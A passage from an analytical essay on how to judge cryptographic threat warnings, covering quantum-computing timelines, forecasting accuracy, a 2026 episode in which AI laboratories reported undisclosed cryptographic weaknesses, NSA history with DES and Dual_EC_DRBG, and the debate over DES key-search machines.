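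In the meantime, error correction is a better thing to watch. Willow's result is one sign of progress, and Cain and colleagues cite error-corrected operations on systems of up to 500 atoms. The main open question is whether what works for hundreds of qubits will work for hundreds of thousands, and a sceptic can still doubt that it will.

### Forty quadrillion years

Experts have also overestimated how long encryption would last. In August 1977, Martin Gardner introduced RSA in his *Scientific American* column and included a message encrypted with a 129-digit number. Ronald Rivest estimated that factoring the number would take 40 quadrillion years. Volunteers factored it in 1994, after about eight months of computing.

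Improvements in algorithms and computers can't explain most of the error, although people often tell this story to show that experts can't foresee them. In their 1978 paper on RSA, Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman printed a table of how long factoring would take with the best method they knew, on a computer doing a million steps a second. For a 200-digit number, far harder to factor than the 129-digit one in the magazine, they gave 3.8 billion years, which is ten million times less than 40 quadrillion. The formula behind their table gives about 23,000 years for 129 digits.

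The 1994 factoring took as much work as a computer executing a million instructions a second would do in about 5,000 years. The 1978 formula was within roughly a factor of five of that, though a step in the formula isn't quite the same as an instruction. Rivest and his colleagues had the mathematics about right, but the famous number was wrong by their own method.

The forecasts would still have misled anyone who read 23,000 years as a date. That figure was for one machine running a million instructions a second, and the volunteers used about 1,600 machines, most of them much faster. Converting an amount of computation into time requires guessing how many computers an attacker has, and few people in 1977 would have guessed that hundreds of strangers would lend theirs by email. The same caution applies to claims today that an attack would take a certain number of years.

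The size of an estimate therefore doesn't show how carefully someone made it. The figure of 40 quadrillion years appeared in a popular magazine, while the better figures appeared in a technical paper that far fewer people read. Readers who see a striking number in the news would benefit from checking whether the same expert has published a different one elsewhere.

### How forecasters have done

One expert's bad forecast shows only that experts can be badly wrong. Measuring how often they are wrong requires many forecasts recorded in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, collected some in 2022 through its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Of the 169 participants, 80 were specialists in subjects such as AI and biology, and 89 were "superforecasters", people with no particular specialty but an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests.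 In 2025 the institute checked the forecasts on questions whose answers had become known.

Neither group was clearly more accurate overall. Both had badly underestimated AI, and mathematics was one of the worst cases. The tournament had asked when an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The median answer was 2035 among the superforecasters and 2030 among the specialists. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance of this happening by the end of 2025, and the specialists 8.6 percent.

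The specialists did better on the Olympiad question, giving what happened 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. By Bayes' rule, someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right about the speed of AI should have moved from 50 percent to about 79 percent in favour of the specialists. The specialists also did better on the other three questions about AI tests. Averaged over all four, they gave 25 percent to what happened, and the superforecasters gave 10 percent. But the four results aren't independent evidence, because one burst of progress in AI would raise the scores on all the tests.

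A good general forecasting record gave some protection against error, but not on a subject that was changing fast. Superforecasters rely on base rates, which usually works well, but AI's past rate of progress was a poor guide to the next three years. Specialists knew more about what was coming but still expected it about five years too late.

This matters for forecasts about new mathematical attacks, which now depend on how good AI becomes at mathematics. An expert who says that factoring will probably stay hard for decades because nobody has found a fast method in decades is making the kind of argument that failed in the tournament. The argument may still be right, because a fast method may not exist, but it deserves less confidence than it did in 2022.

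This applies less to quantum computers, because AI can't speed up chip manufacturing as much as it speeds up the search for a proof. But it can help with the designs, and Babbush and colleagues note that researchers have begun using it to look for better error-correcting codes. Mosca and Piani's respondents answered before any of the 2026 designs appeared, and it would be interesting to know how many of them had allowed for AI.

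Technology forecasts should move closer only in the parts that depend on how fast AI improves. People who move every forecast closer after one embarrassing miss can end up just as wrong in the other direction, and the 2019 survey panel already looks too optimistic to later panels.

### Weighting experts by their answers

If experts differ in how well they judge probabilities, it seems wasteful to count them all equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for weighting them differently, which engineers have used to assess risks such as nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions. Before the real questions, each expert answers test questions from the same field. The organizer knows the answers, or soon will, but the expert doesn't. For each quantity, the expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90 percent of the time.

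Cooke scores experts on their calibration, judged here by how often the true values fall inside their ranges, and on how narrow those ranges are. Narrowness matters because anybody can be well calibrated by giving uselessly wide ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, but an expert whose calibration is bad enough gets no weight.

Suppose two experts each answer ten test questions with ranges they are 90 percent sure contain the truth. The first expert's ranges contain it nine times and the second expert's four times. If each of the second expert's ranges really had a 90 percent chance of containing the truth, a result this poor would happen about once in 7,000 tries. Cooke's method would give that expert almost no weight on the real questions, no matter how eminent they were.

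In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 professional studies that had used it. They set the weights using most of the test questions in each study, then checked them against the rest. The weighted combination beat a plain average in 26 of the 33 studies. It won in 32 when scored on the same questions that had set the weights, so failing to hold questions back can exaggerate the method's advantage. On the held-back questions, that advantage came from narrower ranges, and the plain average was somewhat better calibrated. Cooke was also judging his own method. Still, 26 out of 33 would be very unlikely if weighting made no difference.

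The Quantum Threat Timeline uses a plain average. Cooke's method would instead weight each panelist, including Peter Shor, by their performance on test questions. The organizers could easily find suitable ones, such as next year's best error rate, the size of the largest working processor, or the lowest published estimate for breaking an elliptic curve. The survey's own short-range forecasts are less useful for this. In 2024, even the higher average gave only about a 14 percent chance of a threatening machine within five years. When nearly everyone expects no such machine, its failure to appear doesn't show who the better judges are.

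Forecasters have to be tested on questions that will be answered soon, so their scores may not show how well they can predict the more distant outcomes people care most about. Someone who is excellent at predicting next year's error rates may be no good at predicting whether an entirely new design will work in 2038.

### Who counts as an expert

It would take experts from at least three fields to assess a claim that AI has found a better error-correcting code, with which a 20,000-qubit machine could break RSA in three days. A specialist in error correction can check the code, people who build hardware can judge whether anybody can manufacture 20,000 such qubits, and an AI researcher can say whether further improvements of this kind are likely to follow soon. None of them is well placed to say whether banks will have replaced RSA by the time such a machine exists, which the people who run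 the banks' systems know best.

Expert labels are a poor guide to what someone knows. "Quantum expert" covers both Gidney, who designs calculations for machines that don't exist, and the people who remove stray heat from existing ones. Eminence in one field also doesn't carry over to another. A great cryptographer's opinion on when quantum computers will arrive may be worth little more than any well-informed reader's, and the same is true of a quantum physicist's opinion on whether lattice-based cryptography is secure.

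It helps to ask each expert only about the part they work on, and to ask what they expect under stated assumptions. Gidney gave this kind of forecast when he said that he couldn't reach 100,000 qubits under his existing assumptions. Webster and colleagues later reached that number by dropping one of those assumptions, so his statement still stands. If he had said that 100,000 qubits would never be enough, readers would have found the later paper much harder to interpret.

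Almost everybody who knows enough to make these estimates also has something to sell, so excluding people with an interest would leave hardly anyone. Alice & Bob's estimate favours cat qubits, and Cain and several colleagues work for Oratomic, a company that hopes to build computers out of atoms. Mosca and Piani's company sells protection from such machines. Ivezic, who criticizes their survey, runs a consulting firm in the same business and recommends his own method of tracking the threat. These interests do more harm to forecasts of when a machine will exist than to estimates of how many qubits a design needs. Competitors can check the calculations behind a qubit estimate and have every reason to challenge them, as Babbush and colleagues did with Webster's. A forecast that the machine will exist by 2034 has no comparable calculations to check, and the budget it helped to secure will be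 spent long before anyone can tell whether it was right.

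## How can a warning be judged when its evidence is withheld?

On 2 December 2026, US agencies urged a faster switch to new encryption because of discoveries they would not describe. The public could not check these discoveries the way outsiders can check a published estimate of how many qubits an attack needs, so it had to judge the warning by who gave it, what those people were doing themselves, and whether their accounts agreed.

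### From rumour to official warning

VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (Axios, 6 December) that the AI companies and the Trump administration had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the National Security Agency (NSA) that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help to unlock encryption. The talks stayed secret for months, so the lack of rumours in September was no evidence that the laboratories had found nothing.

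By 25 November some of it had leaked, and Aaronson wrote of a cryptographic bombshell, though he wasn't sure what it was. The night before, OpenAI had posted a proof that settled how fast computers can multiply large matrices, a question open since the late 1960s. With results like that appearing overnight, outsiders couldn't easily tell a wild rumour from a real result about to be published. According to *The world is not ending*, another Axios report (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the speculation peaked with rumours that AI was close to settling P versus NP.

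On 30 November Anthropic published its lattice papers, so in this case outsiders could read both the work and an independent assessment of it. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), made up of outside cryptographers, released its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. Several of its members had received the results on 16 November. The assessment found that the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks on NIST's lattice standards, which are themselves far from feasible. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on a quantum computer would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of those standards.

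The attack's running time grows roughly like n^(log n), where n is the size of each structured block in the lattice. The attack's advantage comes as n grows, but the standards keep n at 256 and add blocks to increase security. At 256, n^(log₂ n) is only 2⁶⁴, but factors left out of that formula push the real running time past 2¹⁰⁰⁰. CIRG expected somebody to improve the attack soon and left open whether improvements would ever make the standards easier to break. It still recommended moving to the standards, because a far smaller quantum computer would break the older systems.

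Two days later the US government issued two statements that seemed to disagree. In one, a press release, the NSA said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", which together with quantum computing posed a "significant threat". In the other, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House cyber office said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, endorsed the call for faster migration. Matishak and Martin (2026) noted in *Feds* that it wasn't clear whether the warning referred to Anthropic's lattice papers or something else.

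The NSA also published guidance telling operators of classified and military networks to find and remove several methods not approved for those networks. Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA does not say in the guidance that anyone has broken or weakened these methods. Schneier, Bellovin (on SMBlog) and Valsorda (2026, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*) each inferred from the list of methods that some widely used elliptic curves are weaker than people had thought. Their agreement is little stronger as evidence than a single opinion, because all three worked from the same document and Schneier and Bellovin both cite Valsorda.

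The two official statements can both be true. A threat that is not "immediate and widespread" could still be immediate but narrow, or widespread but years away. The NSA's press release was also meant for a narrower audience, people who must keep secrets for decades, while the joint statement was for everybody. But few readers read official statements this closely, and Caputo and colleagues report that even security experts struggled to work out how severe the threat was.

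In a short note added on 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the research "reported by Anthropic" and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, observed that the note seems to cover only the published lattice papers. The note named no algorithm, and a reader couldn't tell whether NIST had assessed the secret findings.

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI filled part of that gap on 5 December with a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses had always existed, were unrelated to the lattice papers, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithm and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. The next day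 VandeHei reported that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. That claim is more alarming than anything in the joint statement, but he doesn't say who told him.

Meanwhile, reports had appeared that the laboratories had paused some of their research. The Information reported on 30 November that OpenAI had paused work on potential breakthroughs in cryptography, and The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had agreed, but two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all had, according to Geo News' reprint of the story, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). They said Google's research had been paused since November, and one said Anthropic's had been paused since October.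 The joint statement does not mention a pause. The NSA, Google and Anthropic did not respond to Reuters, and OpenAI referred it to the joint statement.

By 7 December, an outsider could be nearly certain that the findings existed, because two companies and three government bodies had said so on the record. The public still had no official word on which systems were affected, how much an attack would cost, or how long it would stay that expensive.

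### Three earlier interventions

The NSA has long given advice about cryptography without fully explaining it. In the 1970s it helped IBM with DES, which scrambles data using eight lookup tables called S-boxes. Neither IBM nor the NSA would explain how they had chosen the numbers in the tables. Critics feared a back door, a hidden weakness that would let whoever planted it read other people's messages.

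In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful new technique for attacking ciphers and found that DES resisted it unusually well. Don Coppersmith, one of the cipher's designers at IBM, explained why in 1994. His team had known about the technique twenty years earlier and had chosen the S-boxes to withstand it. After discussions with the NSA, they kept quiet because explaining the choice would have revealed the technique.

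The secret part of DES was sound, and the flaw was its short key length, which was public. The NSA had persuaded IBM that 56 bits were enough.

Dual_EC_DRBG is a random-number generator that the NSA designed and NIST standardized in 2006. Keys are made from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the generator's output can work out the keys. Dual_EC_DRBG was much slower than the alternatives and relied on constants that nobody had explained. In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever picked the constants could have kept a matching secret number that would make the output predictable, but they couldn't tell whether anyone had done so.

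In 2013 newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had planted a weakness in the standard. Reuters then reported that the agency had paid RSA Security $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its products. RSA Security denied knowingly weakening anything. NIST dropped the generator in 2014, but the NSA has never confirmed that the generator had a back door. Researchers later found that an intruder had put different constants into firewalls made by Juniper Networks, so the danger wasn't limited to the NSA.

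In 2015 the NSA confused people by changing its advice. Bellovin recounts on SMBlog that in 2005 it had urged a move from RSA to elliptic curves. Ten years later it told partners who hadn't yet moved not to spend heavily on doing so and to prepare instead for quantum-resistant methods, although these had no standards yet. *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (2015), by Alfred Menezes and Neal Koblitz, who co-invented elliptic-curve cryptography, examines the resulting theories without reaching a firm answer. Some people thought the agency had found a weakness in elliptic curves or knew of a breakthrough in quantum computing. Others thought it was trying to mislead Russia and China, or wanted some distance from elliptic curves after the Dual_EC_DRBG scandal.

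Nothing made public since the notice has confirmed a hidden reason for it. NIST called for proposals the following year and issued standards in 2024, much as the notice had led people to expect. The reason may simply have been that it makes little sense to pay for one change of encryption shortly before a second.

### Signs that a warning is credible

| Case | What the informed did | Independent discovery | What outsiders could check | Outcome |
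|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES S-boxes | US government used DES, but not for classified data | none for about 15 years | key length | S-boxes sound, key too short |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | NSA reportedly paid a company to use it | possible back door found within 14 months | unexplained constants | withdrawn |
| 2015 notice | NSA told partners to hold back spending | none | public progress on quantum computers | standards in 2024, no hidden reason confirmed |
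| 2026 warning | companies brought their own migration forward | two laboratories, by their own account | the replacement standards | open |

These cases suggest that a speaker's motive is a poor basis for judging a claim, though it is what people look at first. The NSA both protects American secrets and reads foreign ones, so it had the same reason to plant a weakness in DES as in Dual_EC_DRBG. Anyone who judged by motive alone would have distrusted both and been wrong about the DES S-boxes. The short key in DES and the unexplained constants in Dual_EC_DRBG, which anyone could examine, were better guides than the agency's motive.

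Considering motive is more useful when we ask what the speaker would gain from a particular statement. If the NSA persuades everyone to abandon a weak method, it loses any chance to exploit the weakness, so the 2026 warning goes partly against its interests. The recommended standards came out of an open competition, and the NSA requires them for its own country's classified systems, which is evidence against the suspicion that it is steering people towards something it can already break. Outsiders can therefore judge the replacements without seeing the secret evidence, which they could not do with the constants in Dual_EC_DRBG.

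The companies are easier to judge by their actions than by their motives, which are mixed. An AI company benefits from seeming powerful, but not from a panic about the internet it depends on. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have moved up their own migration from several years away to the first half of 2027, and that critical systems will finish sooner. Geo News reports that Google and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, are also moving faster. This work takes engineers away from other projects, so a company that knew the danger was trivial would have little reason to do it.

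The strength of this evidence depends on what the companies would have done anyway. Matishak and Martin describe an executive order from June 2026 that had already set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the government's most important systems, and estimates of how powerful a quantum computer would need to be had been falling all year. To use invented numbers, suppose the companies would announce such a speed-up 90 percent of the time if the findings were serious and 15 percent of the time if they were not. The likelihood ratio is then 6, which would raise the probability that the findings are serious from 50 percent to about 86 percent. So far the companies have only announced a plan, and the estimate should come down if they haven't finished by the summer of 2027.

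Google didn't announce its reported standstill, so it can't have been trying to impress anybody. But the company reportedly stopped because the NSA asked it to, so the standstill is better evidence of how worried the NSA was than of Google's own view.

Financial markets also reacted, and Caputo and colleagues report that Bitcoin plunged while the shares of cybersecurity companies soared. Risking money on a warning is evidence for it only when the people doing so have information that others lack. Most of these investors had read the same statements as everyone else, so their trades add almost no evidence.

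Separate discovery by two laboratories makes a mistake less likely, but the two companies build similar models and could both make the same mistake. Without dates, outsiders also can't rule out that a rumour about one laboratory's result prompted the search at the other. The claim of separate discovery comes from the companies, though a false claim would be risky because the government has seen both sets of results.

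Agreement between statements counts for less when the speakers have consulted each other. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge "close consultation" with the government about what to disclose and when, and Caputo and colleagues describe the statements of 5 December as coordinated. Their agreement that there is no immediate threat is therefore closer to one assurance than several. The confusion on 2 December is some evidence that nobody had staged the warning, because anyone trying to frighten people would probably have left out the reassuring sentence.

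Some details are consistent with each other and show no sign of having been planned. Two days after Anthropic published an attack on the lattice standards, the NSA issued guidance that left them in place, as one would expect if the agency was concerned about something else. The companies confirmed on 5 December that it was.

All these signs help show whether a finding exists and whether the people who know about it take it seriously, but they are very little help in judging how practical an attack is. An agency that must protect secrets for 75 years would reasonably hurry to defend against an attack that no one could afford to carry out until 2045, and outsiders would see much the same hurry if the attack were two years away.

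### What secrecy can protect

Keeping the attack method secret is easy to defend. Replacing cryptography takes years, and criminals would have access to a published method from the first day. The team that forged a web certificate in 2008 withheld critical details of its method for the same reason. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials also fear China could steal the laboratories' work and build on it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has publicly accepted that the government should decide who sees what, calling code-breaking research a "huge national security issue".

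The case for hiding which algorithms are affected is weaker. Naming one would tell attackers where to look, and people find a weakness more easily once they know it exists. But the official guidance already contained a list, and Valsorda published his inference from it on the same day. If he is right, withholding the names hid them only from non-specialists, and if he is wrong, engineers are now hurrying to change the wrong systems. Soghoian fears that people working from such incomplete information will panic and rush into costly upgrades.

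A long halt to research is the hardest policy to defend. According to Geo News, the NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive AI-backed cryptography and let the agency see significant findings first. It also wants to limit what commercial users can do. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The rules would be the strictest American limits on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and eventually failed to control the use and export of many encryption programs.

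Goldwasser argues for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Soghoian told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that major companies and independent experts think the controls would harm national security. Some of these critics have commercial interests at stake, but their argument has some historical support.

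Mathematical discoveries can stay secret for years. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, found what is now called RSA in 1973, and Rivest, Shamir and Adleman found it independently four years later. The technique that IBM's designers hid stayed secret for about sixteen years. In 2026 two laboratories separately found weaknesses "in recent months". This suggests that a discovery made with AI may stay secret for much less time, because anyone with a similar model can run a similar search.

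One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the lead. Schneier thinks a halt will help for a few months, until models that anyone can download catch up.

A pause of a few months could still help if defenders use it to protect the most important systems, and findings can't be stolen before they are made. But the same research would show whether the replacements are sound, so a halt would delay that too. Reuters' other source said that some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. A short pause tied to specific defensive work therefore seems reasonable, while an indefinite one would mostly hold back the laboratories that report what they find.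 People who have seen the findings may know something that changes this judgement, but they haven't said so.

### Letting outsiders check

Those who keep a method secret can still brief independent experts and let them publish a verdict, so that the public doesn't have to take everything on trust. Anthropic did this with the lattice papers, and in two weeks CIRG was able to estimate the resources the attack would require and recommend what users should do. The papers came out at the same time as the verdict, so others could check it, but much of the verdict would have been useful without them.

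Nothing comparable exists for the undisclosed findings. Soghoian understands that the outside experts who know about them have promised secrecy and would risk losing access if they spoke. He wants cryptographers to be free to talk after being briefed, and he wants NIST, rather than the NSA, to speak for the government. It would help if experts answered even a few fixed questions. They could say whether the result is correct, whether anyone has the resources to use it against keys of the size now deployed, and which methods it does not affect, without describing how it works.

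Such a review took place in 1978, when the US Senate's intelligence committee investigated the NSA's role in DES. Its published, unclassified summary concluded that the agency had not tampered with the design. The committee was right about the S-boxes, though many critics remained unconvinced until 1990. But it also repeated IBM's view that the key was more than adequate for commercial use. Reviewers who see secret evidence can settle what it contains, but their judgement on other questions deserves no special weight.

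The briefed experts can also judge only what they receive. CIRG asked the laboratories to report what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each. The lattice papers reassured Valsorda because they suggested that the laboratories had attacked the new standards and that these were the best attacks they had found. That inference depends on the laboratories publishing their best attacks, which outsiders can't confirm.

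A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing why, so readers can take less on trust. Babbush and colleagues used one to support their estimate that breaking Bitcoin's elliptic curve would take half a million qubits. They kept their quantum circuits secret but published a proof that they had circuits of the size they claimed. A program counted each circuit's operations and tested it on inputs the designers couldn't choose. Anyone can use the proof to verify that the program gave the reported results.

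The proof covers only the circuits. The estimate of half a million physical qubits also depends on assumptions about error rates and hardware, which readers must judge in the usual way.

A laboratory whose attack already runs could demonstrate it by breaking fresh public keys, in a test like the RSA challenge numbers. If the attack still takes too many resources to run, the laboratory would need to prove a theorem about how many it requires. In 2024, Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh built a zero-knowledge system that can verify some proofs written in Lean without revealing them, though it worked poorly on long ones. Many good attacks also rely partly on unproved assumptions that work in practice, so there is no complete proof to check. Any such proof would also have to state which algorithm it concerned, which the agencies and the companies have so far declined to do.

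## Is it reasonable to demand proof or a demonstration before acting?

A bank that read the warning of December 2026 could have replied that it would change its encryption once somebody had broken a real key, or at least published a proof that they could. How reasonable this is depends on whether the bank would wait only to believe the warning or also to prepare for it.

### The case for waiting

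Anyone who had insisted on proof or a demonstration would not have acted on any of the six mistaken announcements from 2021 to 2026, and would have lost nothing. The rule also helps when the source is self-interested. A company that sells post-quantum products has a motive to exaggerate, but if it claims to have factored a number, others can check the claim by multiplying the factors.

Checking claims also takes scarce expert time. Chen's paper alone occupied some of the few people able to check it for eight days. Acting too soon is risky too, because replacements are usually newer and less tested than the systems they replace. Anyone who moved from elliptic curves to SIKE in early 2022 would have been relying on a broken system by August.

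Cryptography has also made much of its progress by asking people to demonstrate their attacks. An attack that anyone can run is the best counterexample to a claim of security. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that such claims should develop through counterexamples. It draws on Karl Popper, who held that scientific theories advance through refutation, and Imre Lakatos, who thought the same of mathematics.

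### Where the demand goes wrong

The trusted system's security is itself an unproven conjecture, so someone who demands proof of an attack but not of the defence is preferring one conjecture to another. Decades of failed attacks are a good reason to start with that preference, but they don't justify ignoring all evidence short of a finished attack.

A demonstration may also come too late. The first people able to break a widely used cipher have good reason to keep quiet about it, as the makers of Flame did with their variant of the attack on MD5. A demonstration in 2040 would not protect an encrypted message that somebody recorded in 2026. Publishing a demonstration can also help attackers, especially if it includes working code.

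These objections are weak when somebody claims to have a working attack, but much stronger when the warning is about what somebody will be able to build in ten years.

### The twenty-million-dollar machine

The dispute over DES, the American standard cipher of 1977, was about a warning of that second kind. A DES key has 56 bits, so there are about 72 quadrillion possible keys. Critics described in detail an attack that simply tried them all, about twenty years before anyone publicly carried it out.

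Whitfield Diffie of Stanford saw the danger when the government published the proposed standard in March 1975. Diffie (1998), in *Foreword to Cracking DES*, recalls first estimating that a $650 million machine could find a key in a week. He and his colleague Martin Hellman then lowered the estimate to $20 million and a day, and published it in June 1977. The machine would use a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, to try every key in 20 hours and find the right one in 10 hours on average.

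Diffie presented the design in August 1976 at a workshop held by the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), which later became NIST. Engineers there estimated that a very similar machine, with a million chips and a running time of 19.8 hours, would cost $72 million (Meissner, 1976, *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology*). They thought nobody could have it running before 1990 and gave it a 10 to 20 percent chance of working. Most of the extra cost came from pricing each chip at $50 instead of $10. A second group at the same workshop made a forecast that is hard to reconcile with this one. It was 80 percent confident that by about 1986 a $10 chip would test two million keys a second, twice the speed that Diffie and Hellman had assumed.

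*Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) records much of the argument at another workshop, held that September. Walter Tuchman, who led the design of DES at IBM, thought the machine would cost ten times Hellman's figure and didn't believe anyone would try to build it. An NBS official saw no scientific basis for the attacks on the cipher. Another told the critics that if something was wrong with its lookup tables, they should say what. The chairman, Julian Bigelow, said all objective evidence showed that searching the keys was impractical at present. He added that nobody could prove the cipher safe from mathematical attack.

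The participants were less strict about their own remedy. They said anyone who needed more security could encrypt everything twice with two different keys. Double encryption takes little more time to break than single encryption, as Landau (2000) explains in *Standing the Test of Time*, but Robert Morris of Bell Labs said it would double the effective length of the key. Encrypting three times does help, and it became the usual fix.

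| Estimate or machine | Cost | Average time to find a key | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffie and Hellman, 1976–77 | $20 million | 10 hours | outline design |
| NBS workshop, August 1976 | $72 million | 10 hours | not before 1990 |
| Tuchman, September 1976 | about $200 million | one key a day | not before 1981 |
| Wiener, 1993 | $1 million | 3.5 hours | detailed design |
| EFF, 1998 | under $250,000 | about 4.5 days | built |

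The machine finally appeared in July 1998. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, built it in less than a year and used it to find a DES key in 56 hours. This was slightly lucky, because the machine had searched only about a quarter of the keys. NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, a retrospective from around 2000, puts the machine's cost even lower, at about $130,000.

EFF built the machine because US officials were still saying that governments couldn't read messages protected by DES, or that reading one would take several months on networks of computers worth millions of dollars. An unsigned memo making similar claims had circulated in Congress in 1996. *NSA response to key length report* (Blaze, 1996) reproduces the memo and says it reportedly came from the NSA. The memo's estimates were about $10 million for research on a first machine and about $1,000 for a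 suitable chip. Blaze and Diffie replied that their own figure of $10 a chip came from a manufacturer's quote. EFF's entire machine cost less than a fortieth of the memo's estimate for research alone.

### Who was right about DES?

The critics' estimate of the machine's price was probably too low for 1977. Hellman said that the cost of computing fell tenfold every five years, which would have brought the price down to $200,000 by 1987. EFF built a machine for roughly that amount in 1998, and it was about eleven times slower than the one he and Diffie had described. Because EFF's machine was small and one-off, a fairer comparison may be the 1993 design by Michael Wiener of Bell-Northern Research. It offered about 57 times as much searching per dollar as the 1977 estimate, but Hellman's rule implies an improvement of about 1,600 times by then.

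The officials were also right about the near future, as far as anyone outside government can tell. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) reported that the overwhelming majority of scientists it consulted thought DES more than adequate for at least five to ten years. Landau judges that it stayed strong until the mid-1990s, several times longer than the government had reason to expect. But EFF called its DES-cracking machine the first unclassified one, and nobody has said publicly whether a classified one existed earlier.

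The critics' second argument was better. According to NIST, they said encrypted data would stay sensitive for more than five years and DES would be very hard to replace once it was widespread. NBS had expected the standard to last about 15 years and had promised to review it every five. After 23 years it was still a federal standard, and American banks still depended on it. The manufacturers said a longer key in 1976 would have delayed the first chips by a year or two.

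People could check that second argument without building anything. A large government could afford the machine at either $20 million or $200 million, so the exact cost mattered less than the time the participants spent on it suggests.

Even the demonstration didn't end the use of DES. Diffie predicted in 1998 that people would go on using it for decades because they had invested so much in it. NIST had begun the project that produced AES, the replacement for DES, in 1997, before EFF's demonstration.

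### Warnings that nothing could refute

The critics of DES named a price and a date, so later readers can see where they went wrong. Many warnings give neither and can't be checked in this way. Herley (2016) shows in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that a successful attack proves a system is insecure, but no observation can refute the claim that it is insecure, because the attack may not have happened yet. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, used a six-character password at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, but that doesn't refute a warning that it will be guessed.

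The same goes for advice of the form "you must do this to be safe". To refute it, somebody would have to find a system that is safe without the precaution, and no observation can show that a system is safe. New attacks therefore add to the list of precautions, and the list never gets shorter. Herley gives the example of a person with 100 accounts who never reuses a password. If the passwords are random and reasonably strong, remembering them and which account each belongs to is like memorizing the first 1,362 digits of pi.

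His remedy is to state what would make a claim false. "Somebody will publicly factor a 1,024-bit RSA number by the end of 2028" can be proved wrong, whereas "RSA is going to fall" can't, because it sets no deadline. Samuel's 2014 forecast that such a number would probably be factored within a couple of years could also be checked, and its failure helped readers judge the forecaster. Claims about "a sufficiently motivated attacker" are harder to check, because if no attack appears, one can say that the attackers weren't motivated enough.

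Sceptics have some grounds for asking for a demonstration, since an attack could refute the claim that a system is secure. But if they accept no other evidence, they will find out only after the system has failed. They can also keep raising the requirement each time somebody meets it, asking for a practical attack after a theoretical one and then for one that needs fewer resources. Volunteers on the internet took five months to find a DES key in 1997 and 39 days in early 1998, and a determined official could still object that it took months and thousands of computers. Sceptics who want to be taken seriously should say beforehand what evidence, short of a full break, would be enough.

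Herley's argument is only about strict refutation. Failed attacks can't refute the claim that RSA has a fatal weakness, but they are still evidence against it.

### How much evidence is enough?

In a 1953 paper, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that this question has no purely scientific answer. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We ask for much better evidence that a drug is free of a lethal poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

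Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report a probability and let other people decide what to do. This is good advice for a cryptographer, but Heather Douglas pointed out in 2000 that judgements about which mistakes are worse affect research long before anyone has a probability to report. One of her examples was research on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, in which pathologists who examined the same liver slides disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the doubtful slides raises the risk of judging a harmless chemical dangerous, and leaving them out raises the risk of missing a dangerous one.

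Estimating the price of a chip in 1976 took the same kind of judgement. A careful engineer who has to build the machine would assume $50 a chip, for fear of running out of money, while a careful bank that relies on the cipher would assume $10. Tuchman's estimate of $200 million was therefore prudent for a builder but rash for a bank. When an expert calls an estimate "conservative", readers can ask which mistake the expert was trying to avoid.

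High stakes are a reason to act on weaker evidence, but they don't make a disaster more likely. People can abuse this reasoning by describing a terrible enough disaster and claiming that hardly any evidence is needed. A false alarm also does harm, which can be large if it leads to a hurried change of encryption. Once someone has estimated the harm from acting on a false alarm and from ignoring a real threat, they can calculate how much evidence to require.

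In 1976, Hellman was willing to agree that DES was probably the best standard the government could issue, but he still wanted a longer key.

### Cowen's demand for a model

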